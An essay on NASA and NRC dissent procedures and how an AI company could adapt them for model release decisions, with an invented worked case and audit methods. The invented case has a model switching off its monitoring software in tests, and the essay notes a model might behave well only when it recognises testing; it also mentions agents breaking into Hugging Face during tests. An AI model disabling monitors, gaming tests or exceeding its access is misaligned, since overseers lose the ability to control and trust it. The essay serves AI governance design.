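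There appears to be no public count of how often people use the process or how often it changes a decision. The same guide mentions "numerous examples" of changes but gives no figures. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC, found that NASA measured the process only through questions in staff surveys.

A common problem is that nobody files a dissent. Hyde and colleagues describe projects where managers accepted a risk and engineers kept complaining about it, but no one forced a final decision.

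The process also failed to prevent serious trouble with Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, which carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 and lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached. In February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap and blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) described meetings in which people yelled, berated safety engineers and ignored dissenting views.

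NASA eventually made the cautious choice, bringing Starliner back empty and the astronauts home on another spacecraft. But some managers still treated objectors badly, even though staff had been able to file formal dissents for well over a decade.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme

The NRC, which licenses American reactors, gives staff two formal ways to object to a decision, neither of which is a veto. They can refuse to concur with a draft decision. Once a decision is final, they can file a differing professional opinion, which a small panel usually reviews before a senior manager rules on it.

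Staff object through the two procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The best figures on results are for objections to final decisions and cover periods that partly overlap.

| Period | Objections | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | 47 | At least two changed a decision |
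| 2004–2014 | 28 | Seven of nine objectors surveyed said the process had added value to the decision |
| 2008–2025 | 63 | Objectors appealed 25 rulings, and one appeal changed the outcome |

None of these figures gives the overall share of objections that changed a decision. The two in the first row come from NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), whose review panel proposed awards for two people because their objections had improved decisions. The panel thought 13 of the 47 objections deserved some recognition, so the number that changed decisions may have been higher. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, looked at dissent channels across the US government and found few public cases in which they had led to change.

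In 2025 the NRC abolished appeals, arguing that changing one disputed ruling in 25 was not worth the effort. That is a weak argument for an agency that prevents reactor accidents. Those changes could easily justify the staff time, and managers may also have ruled more carefully because they knew someone could appeal.

A dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows that it can be hard to tell whether an objection succeeded. In December 2016, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended the limit to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC official who oversaw the plant's inspectors, objected that the extensions broke the agency's own rules.

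Lochbaum (2017), a critic of the agency, reports in *NRC's Decision Making* that the review panel made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. For example, under the NRC's guidance, staff were not supposed to consider requests for more than 14 days, and the agency had refused a similar request from another plant. A majority of the panel still concluded that the approvals were right. Management had chosen three of its four members, and the fourth came from Pruett's list of candidates. The panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had ended, so even a finding entirely in Pruett's favor would have come too late to shut the reactor down.

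The NRC has since made both procedures much faster. Disputes over drafts used to take 59 working days on average, and the target for a differing opinion was 135. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), former officials said that some cases took years. The new targets are 11 to 15 working days for drafts and 11 to 21 for final decisions. Reviewers now rank each objection by its importance to safety and do no other work until they finish. The first two trials took an average of 7.5 days, but two cases are too few to show whether the faster reviews are as thorough.

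### The steps, in order

An AI company could combine parts of both agencies' procedures with findings from other fields. No organisation has tested the whole combination, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. List the decisions covered and the default | Arithmetic and past incidents |
| 2. Collect written estimates before discussion | Experiments |
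| 3. Give at least two real sceptics full access | Experiments support having one; having two is a judgement |
| 4. Require a written reply to their case | Judgement, informed by agencies' practice |
| 5. Require an independent body's consent | Arithmetic, correlations from company boards, and judgement |
| 6. Let one named person pause work briefly | Judgement |
| 7. Set a deadline | Judgement, informed by the NRC's delays |
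| 8. Record dissent and protect dissenters | Surveys show the problem; the remedy is a judgement |

The company should write its list before any model is in dispute. The list should cover training, testing and internal use as well as releases, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of a model the company never intended to release. By default, the company should not take any step it can't undo. Staff may try to get around the list by calling a release a "preview" or dividing it into small parts, so someone outside the project should decide whether a borderline case is on the list. Palo Verde's owner, for example, made its request in two stages, which the NRC's procedures did not address.

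Next, each decision-maker privately writes down the chance of a defined harm within a defined period, such as an event that kills more than 1,000 people within a year of release. Groups share fewer facts when their leader states a preference first, and averaging independent estimates made intelligence analysts more accurate. This step achieves little if everyone already knows what the chief executive wants. People are bad at telling a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, so they should also write down what they think would have to go wrong.

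The sceptics should be people who actually doubt that the model is safe, since assigned devil's advocates did less well in experiments. They need access to the model and the raw test results, permission to question staff, and time free from other work. A second sceptic can cover when the first is absent, and makes the objection harder to dismiss as one person's obsession. The independent body should choose at least one of the sceptics. The company should ask each candidate beforehand what evidence would change their mind, to rule out anyone who would oppose every release.

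Executives then have to answer the sceptics in writing. AI researchers have proposed that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Safety Cases* that reviewers also consider a "risk case" arguing the opposite, which the sceptics could write. Under the NRC's procedure for drafts, according to Lutz and Cole, managers must summarise the objection in their own words, and the objector must sign the summary before the review continues. A similar rule would prevent executives from rebutting an argument that nobody made. They could still concede most of the sceptics' points and go ahead anyway, much as the NRC did at Palo Verde, so they should also state in their reply which points would stop the release if true.

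Requiring an independent body's consent goes further than NASA and the NRC do, where dissenters can only appeal to managers of the same organisation. The case for requiring consent rests on the arithmetic of wrong approvals and on Korean boards, whose outside directors often changed the plans they opposed. Executives should not be able to dismiss the body's members or choose what information they see. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports to the board. The team could also tell the independent body what executives had left out. The body could still become too friendly with the company, or too cautious because the public would blame it for a disaster but not for a delay.

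A committee may need days to meet, so one named person should be able to pause work immediately, for up to a week. Only the independent body should be able to extend the pause, so that one person can't block a model forever. The person might also never use the power for fear of looking foolish, so the company should say in advance that it expects some false alarms. It should also name a deputy for nights and holidays.

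A deadline of perhaps 21 days prevents an objection from dragging on for months. The 21 days should start only when the sceptics have everything they asked for, or executives could hand over the worst results on day 20. If the body has not consented by the deadline, the default applies until somebody produces new evidence. Members who like the default could just let the deadline pass, so anyone who withholds consent should have to give a reason.

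Finally, the company should record every dissent and protect the dissenters. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described an NRC survey of staff who had objected to drafts. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. These are the objectors' own accounts, and some may have had poor reviews for other reasons.

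In a smaller survey of people who had objected to final decisions, all nine told the NRC (2014) that management had heard them, and six had received awards. But the NRC surveyed only objectors who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left because of bad treatment. Across the agency, 18% of staff thought objecting could harm their careers and another 46% were unsure.

Both agencies forbid retaliation, but a manager can disguise it as an ordinary bad review. For two years after an employee dissents, a company could have someone outside the employee's department approve decisions about the employee's pay and promotion. Nobody has tested whether this would make people more willing to object.

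### An invented release decision

The company, model and figures in this example are invented. A company wants to sell a model that can run customers' computer systems for days without supervision. In 3 of 200 tests, the model switched off the software monitoring it. Engineers then discovered a bug that might have made doing so look like part of the task. The 21-day clock starts, and on day 5 a competitor announces that it will release a similar model on day 10.

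Five people, including two sceptics, estimate the chance that the release will lead to a catastrophe within a year. They agree that the chance is 0.1% if the bug explains the test result and 10% if it doesn't. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how likely the bug is to explain the result.

| Member | Chance that the bug is not the explanation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
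| Head of product | 0% | 0.1% |
| Chief executive | 1% | 0.2% |
| Head of research | 3% | 0.4% |
| First sceptic | 19% | 2% |
| Second sceptic | 100% | 10% |

The company has already decided not to release any model with more than a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. This amounts to treating a catastrophe as about 200 times as bad as withholding a safe model.

Under the first rule, a majority of the five decides. Three of them put the risk below 0.5%, so the group votes three to two for release on day 6, and the model goes on sale on day 9. The average of the five estimates is 2.5%, five times the limit, but the size of the minority's estimates doesn't affect the vote. The result would have been the same if the second sceptic had written 0.6% or 60%.

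Under the second rule, the release also needs the consent of an independent committee. On day 6 the committee notices that the dispute is about the bug and asks the engineers to fix it and run 1,000 new tests. If the model really switches off its monitor 1.5% of the time, it should do so in about 15 of these tests, and the chance that it never does is less than one in a million. When the results arrive on day 14, the model has switched off the monitor in 12 tests. All five now put the risk close to 10%, and the committee refuses consent. The company has to retrain the model and start a new clock.

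If there had been no such cases in the new tests, the committee would have consented, and the model would have gone on sale on about day 17, a week after the competitor's. A fair comparison has to include this possibility, because on day 6 nobody knew what the result would be.

| | Majority of the five | Independent consent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on day 6 | Release | Repeat the test |
| Date of release | Day 9 | Day 17 if the new tests are clean, otherwise none |
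| Chance of catastrophe, as judged on day 6 | 2.5% | Less than 0.1% |

The drawback of the second rule is a 75% chance of delaying a safe model by eight days. By the company's own figures, releasing the model on day 9 is worse than never releasing it, so the fear of losing customers can't justify releasing it then.

The executives might argue that the competitor will create the same danger anyway. The added risk would fall below 0.5% only if the competitor's release made four-fifths of the danger unavoidable. That is possible if the two models share a flaw and the first one to fail does all the damage, but the executives should have to make this argument in their written reply. The company should also tell the competitor and the government about the test result, since the competitor may not have looked for the problem.

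The second rule does well here partly because a test could settle the dispute in eight days. Without such a test, the committee should refuse consent, even though there would be a 75% chance that the model was fine. A model that recognised it was being tested could also have behaved well in all 1,000 tests.

The company should use the average to decide when to investigate further, not to approve or block a release automatically. With five members and a limit of 0.5%, anyone who writes down more than 2.5% pushes the average over the limit whatever the others write, so one member could block a release by exaggerating. The limit can matter more than the voting rule. At 0.02%, the limit suggested by the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, even the head of product would have had to vote no.

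### Checking whether dissent matters

Several years without a catastrophe would not show that the procedure works, so the company needs tests that produce results sooner.

One way to test the procedure is to plant flaws for reviewers to find. An auditor takes the safety documents for an old or fictional model, inserts a serious flaw, such as a missing test or a result that contradicts the summary, and submits them for review. The auditor makes sure that no real release depends on the outcome. A procedure that catches 80% of such flaws would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time, so even a few planted flaws can expose a procedure that barely works. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and an auditor may choose flaws that are easier to find than real ones, so the company should base some planted flaws on real problems it discovered late. An internal audit team like the one Schuett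 proposed would be well suited to run these tests, as long as the executives whose decisions it checks don't control it.

Auditors can also score forecasts of events that happen more often than catastrophes. In the invented case, they could ask each member how likely the model is to switch off its monitor in the new tests. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the model did switch off its monitor, the first sceptic, who said 19%, would score 0.66, and the head of product, who said 0%, would get the worst possible score of 1.

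One result proves little, but after 50 or 100 such questions the company would know whose confidence to discount. It should still be slow to discount someone for false warnings of disaster.

The most obvious measure is the share of objections that change a plan, though auditors first have to define what counts as a change. At Palo Verde, the NRC's approvals stood, but the panel recommended new guidance for similar cases. A company should count changes to the disputed decision separately from changes to later practice, because only a change to the decision could have prevented harm in that case.

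Suppose the sceptics have objected 40 times and no plan has changed. By the rule of three, the true share of objections that change a plan could still be as high as about 7%. If objections succeeded 4% of the time, as the NRC's appeals did, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no changes in 40 cases.

Even a true rate of zero would have several possible explanations. Executives may be ignoring good objections, or the objections may all have been wrong. Engineers may have fixed the serious problems before the sceptics saw the plans, because they knew someone would check. Or employees who know about the worst problems may be too frightened to tell the sceptics, who then argue about minor ones. Harrison similarly notes that the number of objections at the NRC could rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

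To find out which explanation is right, auditors could compare early drafts of the plans with the versions the sceptics received. They could also give outside experts a random sample of the objections, without saying how the company responded, and ask which ones should have changed the plan. If the experts think most of the objections should have changed it, the executives are ignoring good advice. If the experts agree with the executives, auditors should interview employees, including some who have left, about objections they never raised.

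NRC managers told Harrison that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is a good reason to let employees object, but a company that relies on its sceptics to prevent a catastrophe needs some evidence that they can change its plans.
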